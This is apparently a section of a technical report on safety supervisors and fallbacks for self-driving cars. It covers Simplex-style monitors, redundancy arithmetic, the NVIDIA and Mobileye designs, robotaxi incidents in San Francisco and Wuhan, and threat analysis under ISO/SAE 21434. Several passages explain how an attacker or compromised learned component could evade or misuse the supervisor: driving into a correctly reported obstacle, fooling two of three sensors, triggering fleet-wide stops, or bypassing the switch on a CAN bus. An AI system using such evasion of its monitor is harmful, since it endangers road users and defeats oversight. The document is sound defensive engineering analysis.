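In their simulation, Bansal and colleagues assumed braking at 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds, a margin of 0.1 metres, and an obstacle 0.75 metres high, about the height of a saloon car's back. These assumptions gave a limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). That implies a guaranteed detection range of about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar has a nominal range of 100 metres. A lidar with more beams would raise the limit.

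The assumed delay looks optimistic. In the same work, the worst measured computing times were 38 milliseconds for detection and 10 milliseconds for the fault check, which would lower the limit to 17.4 m/s. Those times exclude the wait for the next lidar scan and the time the brakes take to build up force. If the whole delay were half a second, as in the example car, the limit would be 14.4 m/s.

Weather has a larger effect. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a lidar's effective range falls tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog. In haze, the simulated sensor's range would fall to 10 metres, limiting the car to about 12 m/s. In dense fog, the range would be one metre, shorter than the 3.9 metres at which the lowest beam reaches the road, so the detector could guarantee nothing at any speed. The supervisor must therefore also detect fog.

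### When Perception Simplex brakes

The supervisor in Perception Simplex holds the car below the speed limit and compares two lists of obstacles, one from the learned detector and one from the lidar detector. It does nothing about lidar obstacles that the learned detector has also reported. For each one the learned detector has not reported, it works out whether the car and the obstacle could collide within the time the car needs to stop. If they could, it brakes fully, and the trip stays suspended until the learned detector recovers.

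This logic protects only against missed obstacles. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps in front of the car. The supervisor brakes until the learned detector reports the deer, then releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. They defend this because the learned planner's choice may be justified, for example by avoiding a worse collision with another vehicle, and the supervisor cannot assess that.

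That is a reasonable choice for accidental faults, but it weakens the design against an intruder. Malicious code that replaced the learned component could report every obstacle correctly and still drive into one, and the comparison would not detect a fault. To cover this case, the supervisor has to apply the stopping-distance rule to everything on the lidar list, whether or not the learned detector also reports it. The supervisor would then overrule some of the planner's legitimate close manoeuvres.

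Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them, and the researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels. The other ten were all one vehicle, which the algorithm had split in two in successive frames. They found no real misses. The count includes the same vehicle in many frames, so there were far fewer separate objects. Even if all 7,565 had been separate objects, finding no misses would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the miss rate is below about one in 2,500. The case for the detector therefore depends mainly on the geometry.

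They also ran 2,400 simulations with Apollo 5.0, Baidu's self-driving software, at speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and with a vehicle 10 to 100 metres ahead. In a third of the runs, they deleted that vehicle from the learned detector's output. Below the limit of 17.71 m/s, the supervised car had the same outcomes as a car that braked as hard as it could from the first instant. Above the limit, the supervised car crashed more often than the one that braked at once.

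The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and, by extension, those moving away. It doesn't cover a pedestrian walking into the lane or an oncoming car, because their movement uses up part of the stopping distance.

### Letting the supervisor use learned outputs

Perception Simplex does not account for lanes, so it may stop the car for a van parked beside its path. Avoiding this would require lane detection, which is a learned function, and safety standards have traditionally kept unverified outputs like these out of the safety layer. In May 2026, several of the same researchers proposed Synergistic Simplex to try to define exactly when the safety layer can use such outputs without harm.

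In this design, when the learned planner proposes an action that fails the safety check, the supervisor first sends back the violated constraint, such as the position of a missed obstacle, and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the same check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the supervisor brakes. The proof is simple because any action the car carries out either has passed the check or is the supervisor's own safe action. Bansal and colleagues assume that the check never approves an unsafe action and that the supervisor always has a safe one available. The second assumption holds only inside the recoverable set, so a designer has to count replanning time as part of the delay before braking.

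The flow from the learned component to the supervisor is riskier. Bansal and colleagues represent the driving software as a graph, in which an arrow from one function to another means that a fault in the first can spread to the second. They then sort the learned functions by their position relative to the obstacle detector:

- The supervisor may use an independent function, which has no path of arrows to or from the obstacle detector. Their example is lane detection.
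- The supervisor may not use an upstream function, which feeds the obstacle detector. An image-processing step would be one.
- They leave out downstream functions, such as the planner, because using them would create a loop that their model can't represent.

The design must preserve the guarantee that a fault in the obstacle detector alone never leads to an unsafe command. The supervisor can use lane information without breaking this guarantee, because when only the obstacle detector is faulty, the lane detector still provides correct information. If the supervisor used the image-processing step, the guarantee would be lost, because a single fault there could disable the obstacle detector and mislead the supervisor at the same time. The original design rules out such a fault.

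The theorem is correct, but it gives no guarantee when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane fault alone has a 20 per cent chance of causing a dangerous command, an unchecked obstacle fault has a 90 per cent chance, and a lane fault has a 50 per cent chance of misleading the supervisor. If both detectors fail, the formulas from Bansal and colleagues give a 92 per cent chance of a dangerous command with no supervisor, 20 per cent with Perception Simplex and 56 per cent with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but they prove only that the total risk lies between that of the original design and that of having no supervisor. If lane faults always mislead the supervisor, it gives no protection when both detectors fail.

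They reply that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes, since a car that misjudges its lane may drift into oncoming traffic with or without a supervisor. This is partly right, but Perception Simplex would still brake for a lorry straight ahead if the lane estimate were wrong. The new design might instead place the lorry in the next lane and only ease off the accelerator.

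How often both functions fail together also depends on what they share. "Independent" here means that neither function uses the other's output. Both may still use the same camera and lidar data, and in the experiments a single end-to-end network, TransFuser++, produced both outputs. A dirty lens could impair both, as could an object or marking that an attacker designed to do so.

Bansal and colleagues ran the main experiments in the driving simulator CARLA, in daylight and without other traffic, with ten runs per design in each scenario. They simulated a missed obstacle by recording the network's commands on an empty road and replaying them with a vehicle parked there. When the vehicle was in the car's own lane, the unsupervised network hit it in all ten runs, while both supervised designs stopped every time. When it was in a neighbouring lane, no design crashed. The unsupervised network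 finished the route in all ten of these runs, in 10.5 seconds on average. Perception Simplex finished once and Synergistic Simplex seven times, and those runs took about 15 seconds.

TransFuser++ can't accept constraints, so a separate test of replanning used another simulator, nuPlan, where the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. The experiments show that the extra information prevents many needless stops, but they assumed correct lane detection throughout, so they don't measure what happens when that information is wrong.

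### How much a second detector is worth

Most cross-checks have no proof behind them, so their value is a matter of probability. Two detectors that each miss one obstacle in a thousand both miss the same one only once in a million, provided that their misses are independent. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of each detector's misses have a cause that affects the other as well. The chance that both miss is then

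0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

or about 51 in a million. Nearly all of this comes from the first term, the shared failures. The usual remedies therefore help less than one might expect. If engineers make both detectors ten times as reliable, independent double misses become a hundred times rarer, but shared ones only ten times rarer. To keep the shared failures from contributing more than one double miss in a million, no more than a thousandth of each detector's misses could have a common cause.

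With several detectors, the designer must also decide how many have to report an obstacle before the car brakes. The figures below assume that each detector misses 1,000 obstacles in a million and raises 1,000 false alarms in a million checks of clear road. They also assume that a shared failure affects all the detectors at once.

| When the car brakes | Misses per million, independent | Misses per million, 5% shared | False alarms per million, independent |
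|---|---|---|---|
| Only detector reports an obstacle | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |
| Either of two does | 1 | 51 | 2,000 |
| Both of two do | 2,000 | 1,950 | 1 |
| Any of three does | 0.001 | 50 | 3,000 |
| At least two of three do | 3 | 53 | 3 |

A majority vote of three subsystems reduces both kinds of error. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Mobileye's RSS paper, also proposes such a majority and gives its miss rate as at most 3cp², where p is the miss rate of a single subsystem and c measures how far the subsystems are from independent. If they are fully independent, c is 1. In the 5 per cent example, c is about 51, so the limit is 153 in a million.

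The same problem affects estimates for whole sensing systems. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), the target is one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours. Multiplying the failure rates of two independent systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours gives one joint failure in 100 million hours, well within the target. If 5 per cent of the failures are shared, the systems fail together about once in 200,000 hours, 50 times as often as the target allows.

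Shared failures have ordinary causes. Fog degrades cameras and lidar together, two networks trained on the same labelled images may both miss whatever the labels left out, and two sensors may depend on the same power supply or clock. Running several copies of the same software doesn't protect against a mistake in that software, because every copy contains it. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes a car that can switch between complete driving systems. In simulated tests where a fault affected the first two systems together, adding a third let the car keep driving more often, even though the third had limitations of its own.

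A team can test whether two detectors fail independently by counting the obstacles that both miss. In 100,000 obstacles, it should expect about five such misses if 5 per cent of failures are shared, and probably none if the detectors are independent. But neither detector logs these misses, so somebody has to find them by other means.

Attackers look for failures that sensors share, and using different kinds of sensor makes such failures harder to construct. To get past a camera network and a geometric lidar detector, an attacker needs an object that the network fails to recognise and that also returns too little laser light. Radar adds a third requirement, but only if the braking rule lets radar trigger braking without the agreement of the other two.

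### NVIDIA's two stacks

NVIDIA supplies the Mercedes-Benz CLA with two stacks, or complete sets of driving software. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end learned stack does the core driving, while a classical safety stack runs in parallel and adds redundancy and guardrails. The learned stack runs Alpamayo, a model that takes in camera images and outputs driving actions. On its product page, NVIDIA describes the classical stack as safety-certified and says it covers both perception and planning. The reason for having two stacks is that end-to-end systems are hard to verify. Marco Pavone, who leads NVIDIA's research on autonomous vehicles, said in 2025 that they "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", which means engineers can't check them piece by piece.

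In a January 2026 speech, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" lets Alpamayo drive if the evaluator is confident that the situation is safe, and otherwise gives control to the classical stack. The evaluator is the supervisor, and the classical stack is the fallback. Huang said that the classical stack had taken six or seven years to build, so it is very different from the small, simple controller of the original Simplex architecture.

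Huang did not say what the confidence is based on. If it comes from Alpamayo itself, the evaluator is an uncertainty monitor that relies on the component it supervises, and an input that deceives Alpamayo may also deceive the evaluator. If it comes from comparing the two stacks, the evaluator is a cross-check, and its value depends on how many sensors and processing steps the stacks share. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, writes that the design provides redundancy across sensing, planning and execution, but gives no figures for shared failures. NVIDIA's descriptions also do not specify whether the classical stack contains neural networks, or whether it can take control when it detects an obstacle but the evaluator would leave Alpamayo in control.

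NVIDIA says that Halos OS, its safety software for driverless taxis, includes deterministic, rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking, and isolates safety-critical functions from faults elsewhere. The company doesn't say which command takes precedence if the emergency braking and the driving stack disagree. The factory-fitted braking in Uber's test car was off partly because that question was unresolved. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, notes that the logic for handing over between redundant systems can itself fail, and that research on driving algorithms tends to neglect this.

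The certificates that Kani lists include a cybersecurity certificate for NVIDIA's engineering processes and conformity of its operating system with the strictest level of the automotive safety standard ISO 26262. An independent assessor has also reviewed the driving software against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. An outsider still can't tell from these how often the evaluator would leave a failing learned component in charge. In the CLA, a human driver must watch the road and can correct such a mistake. NVIDIA describes the same pairing of stacks in the new Mercedes S-Class as ready for Level 4, where the car no longer relies on a human driver to step in.

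### Mobileye's Primary, Guardian and Fallback

Mobileye has published its switching rule. *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes the company's basic layout. Mobileye builds two models of the surroundings, one from cameras only and one from radar and lidar, and applies RSS to each, whereas many developers combine data from all their sensors into one model. The camera system is the main one, and the radar and lidar system is the back-up.

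Two systems can disagree, however, and the disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. A third could break the tie if the decision were simply whether to brake. But as Mobileye points out in its account of a 2024 lecture by its chief executive and chief technology officer, three systems may propose three different paths, and then there is no majority. In the company's solution, the Primary and the Fallback are both full self-driving systems, and each proposes a trajectory. A third part, the Guardian, only checks whether the Primary's trajectory is valid. If it is, the car follows it, and if not, the car follows the Fallback's.

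According to Mobileye's slides, if each part fails independently with a probability of at most ε, the error of the whole system is of the order of ε². The car follows a bad trajectory only if at least two parts fail: the Primary is wrong and the Guardian approves it, the Primary and Fallback are both wrong, or the Guardian rejects a good Primary and the Fallback is wrong. With ε at one in a thousand, the total probability is at most about three in a million. If 5 per cent of failures are common to all three parts, it rises to around 50 in a million, as with the majority vote.

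Under the rule, the Guardian can veto the Primary but not the Fallback, and the Fallback can't veto anything. Mobileye illustrates this with a camera as Primary, radar as Guardian and lidar as Fallback. If the camera and radar both show a clear road and the lidar detects an obstacle, the car doesn't brake. Letting any one sensor trigger braking would avoid this but triple the number of unnecessary brakings, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025). An attacker can therefore hide an obstacle by deceiving the camera and the radar, even if the lidar works perfectly. An attacker who can only make the Guardian reject good trajectories can still choose when the car follows the Fallback's trajectory, and the rule provides no check on that trajectory.

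The arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture, but its safety argument is different. Simplex relies on a small supervisor and a fallback that engineers have verified. Mobileye's Fallback is as ambitious as its Primary, and Mobileye's theorem is about probabilities. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require the complete system to go at least as long between failures as human drivers do and to eliminate unreasonable risk. They refer readers to a separate paper for the technical details. The company's shorter accounts leave out what the Guardian checks, how much of it is learned, and how often the parts fail together.

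The missing figure for joint failures matters because Mobileye treats the chance of missing a critical object as the product of each subsystem's chance of missing it. It tested the subsystems in separate fleets, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and says this reduces the driving needed for validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands. Separate fleets can measure how often each subsystem fails, but measuring how often both fail at the same moment would require a car carrying both.

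## Choosing what the car does after a takeover

Whether a takeover makes anyone safer depends on the fallback. The example car's fallback has so far been to brake to a stop in its lane, but designers can choose gentler or harsher responses. Gentler responses disturb traffic less but need more of the car to be working, possibly including the part that caused the takeover.

### Six fallbacks, from slowing down to cutting the power

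| Fallback | What must still work | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the speed | The whole driving system | The learned component is blind or hostile, or the surrounding traffic is much faster |
| Ask a remote human | Cameras, a radio link, a free assistant and a safe way to wait | The car has only seconds to act, or many cars need help at once |
| Pull over | Steering, brakes, power and a view to the side and rear | The road has no free shoulder, or someone is beside or under the car |
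| Stop in the lane | Brakes, and enough steering to follow the lane | The car is at a junction, on a railway crossing, on a fast road or in the way of an ambulance |
| Brake hard | Brakes and tyre grip | Another vehicle is close behind, or the car is on a slippery bend |
| Cut the power | A relay, and brakes that engage without power | The car is moving and would roll on |

A speed limit leaves the learned component driving but makes its mistakes easier to correct. Halving the example car's speed to 7.5 m/s cuts its stopping distance from 26.25 metres to 8.4 metres. Slowing down is a good response to fog but a poor one to an intruder who controls the steering.

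A remote human can't prevent an imminent collision. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to assistants in the United States and 250 to those abroad, so a question and its answer spend 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in transit. If the assistant needs another five seconds to understand the scene, a car at 15 m/s travels 75 metres in those five seconds. The car has to stop first or find another safe way to wait. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven US companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, remote assistants generally advise the driving system and do not steer, although Tesla's can drive a car at up to 10 mph. Either arrangement gives an attacker another possible point of entry.

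Pulling over is closest to what a careful driver would do, but it is the hardest fallback to build. The car has to find a free stretch of kerb, check for cyclists on the inside and steer into the gap, which requires most of the parts of a driving system. If the supervisor took over because the perception network had missed something, the fallback can't rely on the same network to find the kerb. The designer therefore needs either a second perception system or a rule that picks the fallback according to the reason for the takeover. Under such a rule, the car can pull over if the planner has crashed but the sensors still work, but if its perception may be faulty, it should stop in its lane within the distance last detected as clear.

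How hard the car brakes matters most to whoever is behind it. Suppose another car follows the example car at 15 m/s, 15 metres (one second) behind, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake at 6 m/s², the follower hits the example car at a closing speed of 9 m/s (32 km/h). If the example car brakes at only 3 m/s² and the follower still brakes at 6 m/s², the gap never falls below about 8 metres. But the example car then needs 45 metres to stop instead of 26.25, so a supervisor that brakes gently has to detect the danger much earlier. One compromise is to brake gently by default and use full braking only when gentler braking would not stop the car before the obstacle.

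Cutting the power works for a factory robot that stops when its motors do, and it depends on little else working. A car at 15 m/s with no power to its motor or brakes would roll for 750 metres if friction and air resistance slowed it by 0.15 m/s². Heavy lorries avoid this problem with spring brakes, which are held open by air pressure and engage when the pressure drops. Cutting power only to the learned component's computer is more useful because it permanently stops a compromised component from sending commands, but something else must then brake the car.

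### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the intended end state a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that the car reaches to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't complete its trip. The standard sets no upper limit on the remaining risk, although the name suggests that it is small. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith describes four years of pushing for a minimum requirement.

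The omission affects how regulators and the public classify a car. A level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith argues that a car may belong at level 3 if it waits for remote help by pausing in an active lane where a human driver would not.

Several companies told Markey's office that if their cars can't reach an assistant in time, they seek a minimal risk condition, typically at the roadside. The office objects in its report that this assumes the car can get to the roadside without the assistant's advice. The objection is fair if the car requested help because it couldn't interpret its surroundings, but weaker if it only needed permission to cross a junction, because it may still be able to park.

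The standard leaves the matter open, so designers have to define an acceptable stop for each kind of road. On a city street, it might be any legal kerb space or, if none is available, the lane itself with hazard lights on, but never a junction, a tram track or the exit of a fire station. On a freeway, it might be only the shoulder. These definitions also change the takeover rule. If the car has to stop on the shoulder and is about to enter a two-kilometre tunnel without one, the last recoverable moment is at the tunnel entrance.

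### When the car must keep working after a fault

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can respond to a fault by shutting down. A lift, for example, can stop between floors without endangering its passengers. A fail-operational system has to keep working after a fault, as an aircraft must in flight. A self-driving car is somewhere between the two. It can shut down at the kerb, but in the fast lane of a freeway it has to keep sensing, steering and braking until it reaches a place to stop.

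Waymo's *Building in layers of safety in a self-driving car* (2016) describes an early design of this kind. A second computer only monitored the main one and, if the main one went offline, pulled the car over or stopped it. It could also avoid stopping in the middle of an intersection. The car kept driving with a minor fault, such as low tyre pressure, but pulled over or stopped for a serious one, such as a failed laser. The takeover works only if whatever disables the main computer leaves the second one with power, sensor data and a connection to the steering and brakes.

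The backup can be less reliable than the main system because it drives so briefly. If crossing two lanes and stopping on the shoulder takes 20 seconds, and the backup fails on average once in 10,000 hours, its chance of failing during the manoeuvre is about one in 1.8 million. But this assumes that the backup was working when the manoeuvre began. If the car tests its backup only at the start of a ten-hour shift, a failure goes unnoticed for five hours on average, and the chance that the backup has already failed when the car needs it is about one in 2,000. Frequent testing therefore improves safety more in this case than a better backup computer would.

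### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

Three incidents between 2023 and 2026 show how a fallback can do harm. There is no known evidence that any of them was an attack.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet, or 6 metres (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Cruise told NHTSA in a recall report that November that its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and so had ordered the car out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended the company's driverless permits.

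Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible. If another car has scraped the robotaxi's door, moving to the kerb clears the lane and protects the passengers. It was dangerous here because the car misidentified what it had hit, and nothing required it to check for a person underneath before moving.

A hazard analysis lists the ways a system can cause harm and what prevents each one. The Cruise case shows that the fallback needs an analysis of its own. Engineers can't mark a hazard as controlled just because the supervisor will take over and pull the car over when the learned component fails. They have to go through the situations in which the fallback might start and work out what each response would do. For example, a passenger may be halfway out of the door, an ambulance may be coming up the shoulder, or a cyclist may be between the car and the kerb.

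After a collision, the safer default is to hold the brakes on until there is positive evidence that nobody is under or against the car. The car's sensors may be unable to provide that evidence, since those on the roof cover little of the ground close to the body. With this default, the car will block a lane after even a trivial scrape until someone has looked, but that is usually much less harmful than moving a car with a person beneath it. The F-16 rescue system's designers made a similar judgement when they ranked "do no harm" above preventing collisions.

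The rule also requires someone to look. For a driverless car, that is usually a remote assistant, and a company employs a limited number of them.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes stop and wait for a remote assistant to confirm first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company added this check, in effect a fallback, as a precaution during its early deployment.

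The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and had few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited for replies at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer among the 829 cars that spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It noted that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the others. Some accounts wrongly report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis because they give the number of stops as the number of cars.

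The delays seriously affected other people. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A state law gave operators until 1 July 2026 to provide a line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds.

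### How a help desk runs out of people

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be more than enough on a normal day and far too few in a blackout. The following invented figures illustrate how quickly a shortage develops.

Suppose a city has 800 cars and 40 assistants available to help them, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. If every car asks for help once an hour, the requests keep about seven assistants busy. Now suppose the traffic lights go out, and each car drives for only four minutes before it meets another signal it is unsure about. The 40 assistants can answer 80 requests a minute, so helping all 800 cars once takes ten minutes. In each ten-minute cycle, a car therefore drives for four minutes, waits in the queue for five and a half, and is helped for half a minute.

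Doubling the number of assistants would cut the wait to half a minute. Halving the number of requests would cut it to a minute and a half without hiring anyone. The real situation is probably worse than calculated, because stationary cars hold up traffic. Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others in pictures of the blackout, so assistants may have to free particular cars first. He adds that a poorly managed queue can make delays compound. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation with real numbers, because all seven companies that Markey's office questioned declined to say how often their cars need help.

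Waymo's remedies mostly reduce the number of requests its cars send to assistants. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and the company can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. This should reduce requests, but it also removes a precaution in the conditions it was meant for. The main evidence for the change is the 7,000 crossings, which Waymo says passed without incident. Taken alone, 7,000 crossings without a crash show with 95 per cent confidence only that the crash rate is below about one in 2,300. Assistants had also confirmed some of those crossings, which makes them weaker evidence about cars that cross without confirmation.

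The fallback also needs a rule for when nobody answers. After waiting for a minute, a car could turn right at the intersection when its path is clear, then park. Without a time limit, the longest wait depends on the length of the queue.

An assistant can answer quickly and still be wrong. The report from Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The companies had told the office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. To reject bad advice, the supervisor has to apply the same checks to an assistant's suggestions as to the learned component's commands. In the school bus case, it would also have needed to recognise the stop sign, which a distance rule doesn't do.

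The regulator asked about the blackout before it let Waymo expand. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that in May its staff requested the company's procedures for major disruptions, and that in August they approved the expansion. San Diego's transit operator had cited the blackout in objecting that stopped cars might block its buses and trams. Staff ruled the objection out of scope, partly because the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for judging whether the cars can operate safely on the road.

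### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across the Chinese city of Wuhan, including some elevated roads. The first calls reached the police at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) quotes a traffic officer who said at least 100 cars were affected. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. The police said that nobody was injured.

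The police attributed the outage to a "system failure", and no more precise cause has been confirmed. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary written a hundred days later, says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk response of stopping where they were. It adds that several vehicles ran into the stopped cars from behind. TechNode (2026) mentions a cloud communication fault only as one possibility that analysts had suggested. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats one passenger's account that a customer-service agent had blamed a network fault. A lost connection is a plausible cause, but in early September FintecDaily wrote that Baidu had still disclosed neither the cause nor its fixes.

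The authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences nationwide, told local governments to review safety and suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The review ended in late June and licensing gradually resumed, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). In early August, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that people could again call the cars in three districts of Wuhan.

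If the commentary is right, each car did what its designers intended. Stopping in the lane may be reasonable when one car loses its connection, but the designers also had to consider what would happen if all the cars lost their connections at once.

An average failure rate can hide this risk. Suppose a city has 500 robotaxis, each driving 5,000 hours a year, and each car stops in traffic for 20 minutes once every 1,000 hours because of a fault of its own. At most moments no car is stuck. If a cloud failure also stops every car once a year, the average car's stops rise only from five a year to six, but that failure leaves 500 cars blocking the roads at once. Ten recovery crews that each clear three cars an hour would need almost 17 hours to remove them. The hazard analysis therefore needs to include the largest number of cars that a single fault can stop at once, as well as the failure rate.

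Designers can reduce that number by making each car less dependent on the connection. A car that loses contact but has healthy sensors can drive to the next suitable kerb and wait there. A draft of a mandatory Chinese safety standard, completed in June, would require something similar. According to 数智研究社, a car would have to respond sensibly using its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

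Operators can also divide the fleet. If five groups of 100 cars use separate servers and receive software updates on different days, a server failure or a faulty update stops 100 cars instead of 500. Server failures may become more frequent because there are more servers, but a city can cope with several small blockages more easily than with one that stops traffic everywhere.

The supervisor is itself a shared dependency, since every car normally runs the same supervisor software. A bug that made the monitor reject valid measurements after a certain date would trigger the fallback across the fleet, even if each car had its own sensors and needed no connection. An attacker who found a way to trigger the fallback deliberately could also affect the whole fleet.

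## Mapping the attack surface before and after the safeguard is added

An attacker who wants to stop a fleet, or keep one car from braking, first needs a way to influence the supervisor. Designers can look for such ways with threat analysis and risk assessment, the procedure in ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard. They have to analyze the car both with and without the supervisor to see what the supervisor changes.

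### The procedure in ISO/SAE 21434

The analysis starts from an item, meaning the components that together carry out one function of the vehicle. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list seven activities that follow. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, apply the procedure to a car's headlamps, an example they adapted from the standard:

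1. List the assets, which are the things worth protecting, and the harm that would follow if an attacker compromised them. One asset is the message that switches the headlamps. If it is wrong, the lamps may go out at night and the car may hit a tree.
2. Describe the threat scenarios that could cause this harm. Here, somebody forges the message.
3. Rate the impact from negligible to severe, considering safety, money, operation and privacy.
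4. Trace the attack paths. One leads from the navigation computer's Bluetooth connection through a gateway to the network that the headlamps use.
5. Rate the feasibility of each path from very low to high.
6. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. Decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or accept it.

The feasibility rating is the least reliable part. In one of the standard's example methods, the analyst adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, and 25 or more means very low. Breier and Hou use this method to rate a physical attack that disturbs a chip while it checks whether a software update is genuine. The total is 27 for the first attacker, who has to work out how to do it, and 11 for somebody who repeats the published attack on their own car.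 If the impact is major, the risk value rises from 1 to 4, although the chip has not changed. The standard's other two example methods rate the feasibility of every attack that needs physical access as very low.

Breier and Hou therefore advise rating such an attack for the person who copies it, unless there is evidence that each new copy takes as much work as the original. This is sensible for a supervisor, which may stay in service for more than a decade. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) points out that the analysis also has to be repeated during that time because threats change.

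### Data flows and the trust boundary

Before listing attack paths, the designer needs a diagram of how information moves through the car. *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (2025) recommends drawing one early, while the design is still a specification. Without a supervisor, the example car has one main flow:

cameras, radar and lidar → learned component → brakes and steering

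Advice from remote assistants and software updates from the manufacturer also reach the learned component, both by radio.

In the car with a supervisor, the learned component and the fallback both send their commands to the switch. A second flow determines which of them gets through:

distance and speed sensors → monitor → switch → brakes and steering

Three more flows into the supervisor carry remote commands (such as an order to stop), updates to its software and settings, and the reset that returns control to the learned component after the supervisor has taken over.

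The designer then marks the trust boundary, which separates what the designer assumes an attacker can influence from what the designer assumes is out of reach. For this car, the monitor, the switch, the fallback and the brakes are inside the boundary. The learned component is outside, so the designer treats its commands as if an attacker had written them. *Certified Control* (2021) treats a monitor as a trusted base only if engineers have isolated it properly and its check is sufficient to ensure safety. The switch also belongs in the trusted base, because a correct monitor is useless if its veto doesn't reach the brakes.

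The distance sensor is on both sides of the boundary, since its electronics may be out of an attacker's reach but the light it measures comes from the street. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) notes that most research on runtime assurance assumes that no adversary interferes with sensing, and *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) found no earlier work on deliberately corrupted monitor inputs in such architectures.

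The diagram must also show the wiring, because an intruder can bypass the switch if the learned component's computer can send messages straight to the brakes. Breier and Hou note that on a CAN bus, a common type of network inside cars, any connected computer can keep the others from transmitting. A monitor on the same bus as a compromised computer might therefore detect the danger but be unable to send its brake command.

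For each flow that crosses the boundary, the designer can go through STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six kinds of threat. Applied to the remote order to stop, it raises these possibilities:

- Spoofing: an outsider sends the order.
- Tampering: somebody alters it on the way.
- Repudiation: the operator can't establish afterwards who sent it.
- Information disclosure: an eavesdropper learns how the fleet responds.
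- Denial of service: jamming blocks a genuine order.
- Elevation of privilege: a login meant for reading diagnostic data also allows its user to send commands.

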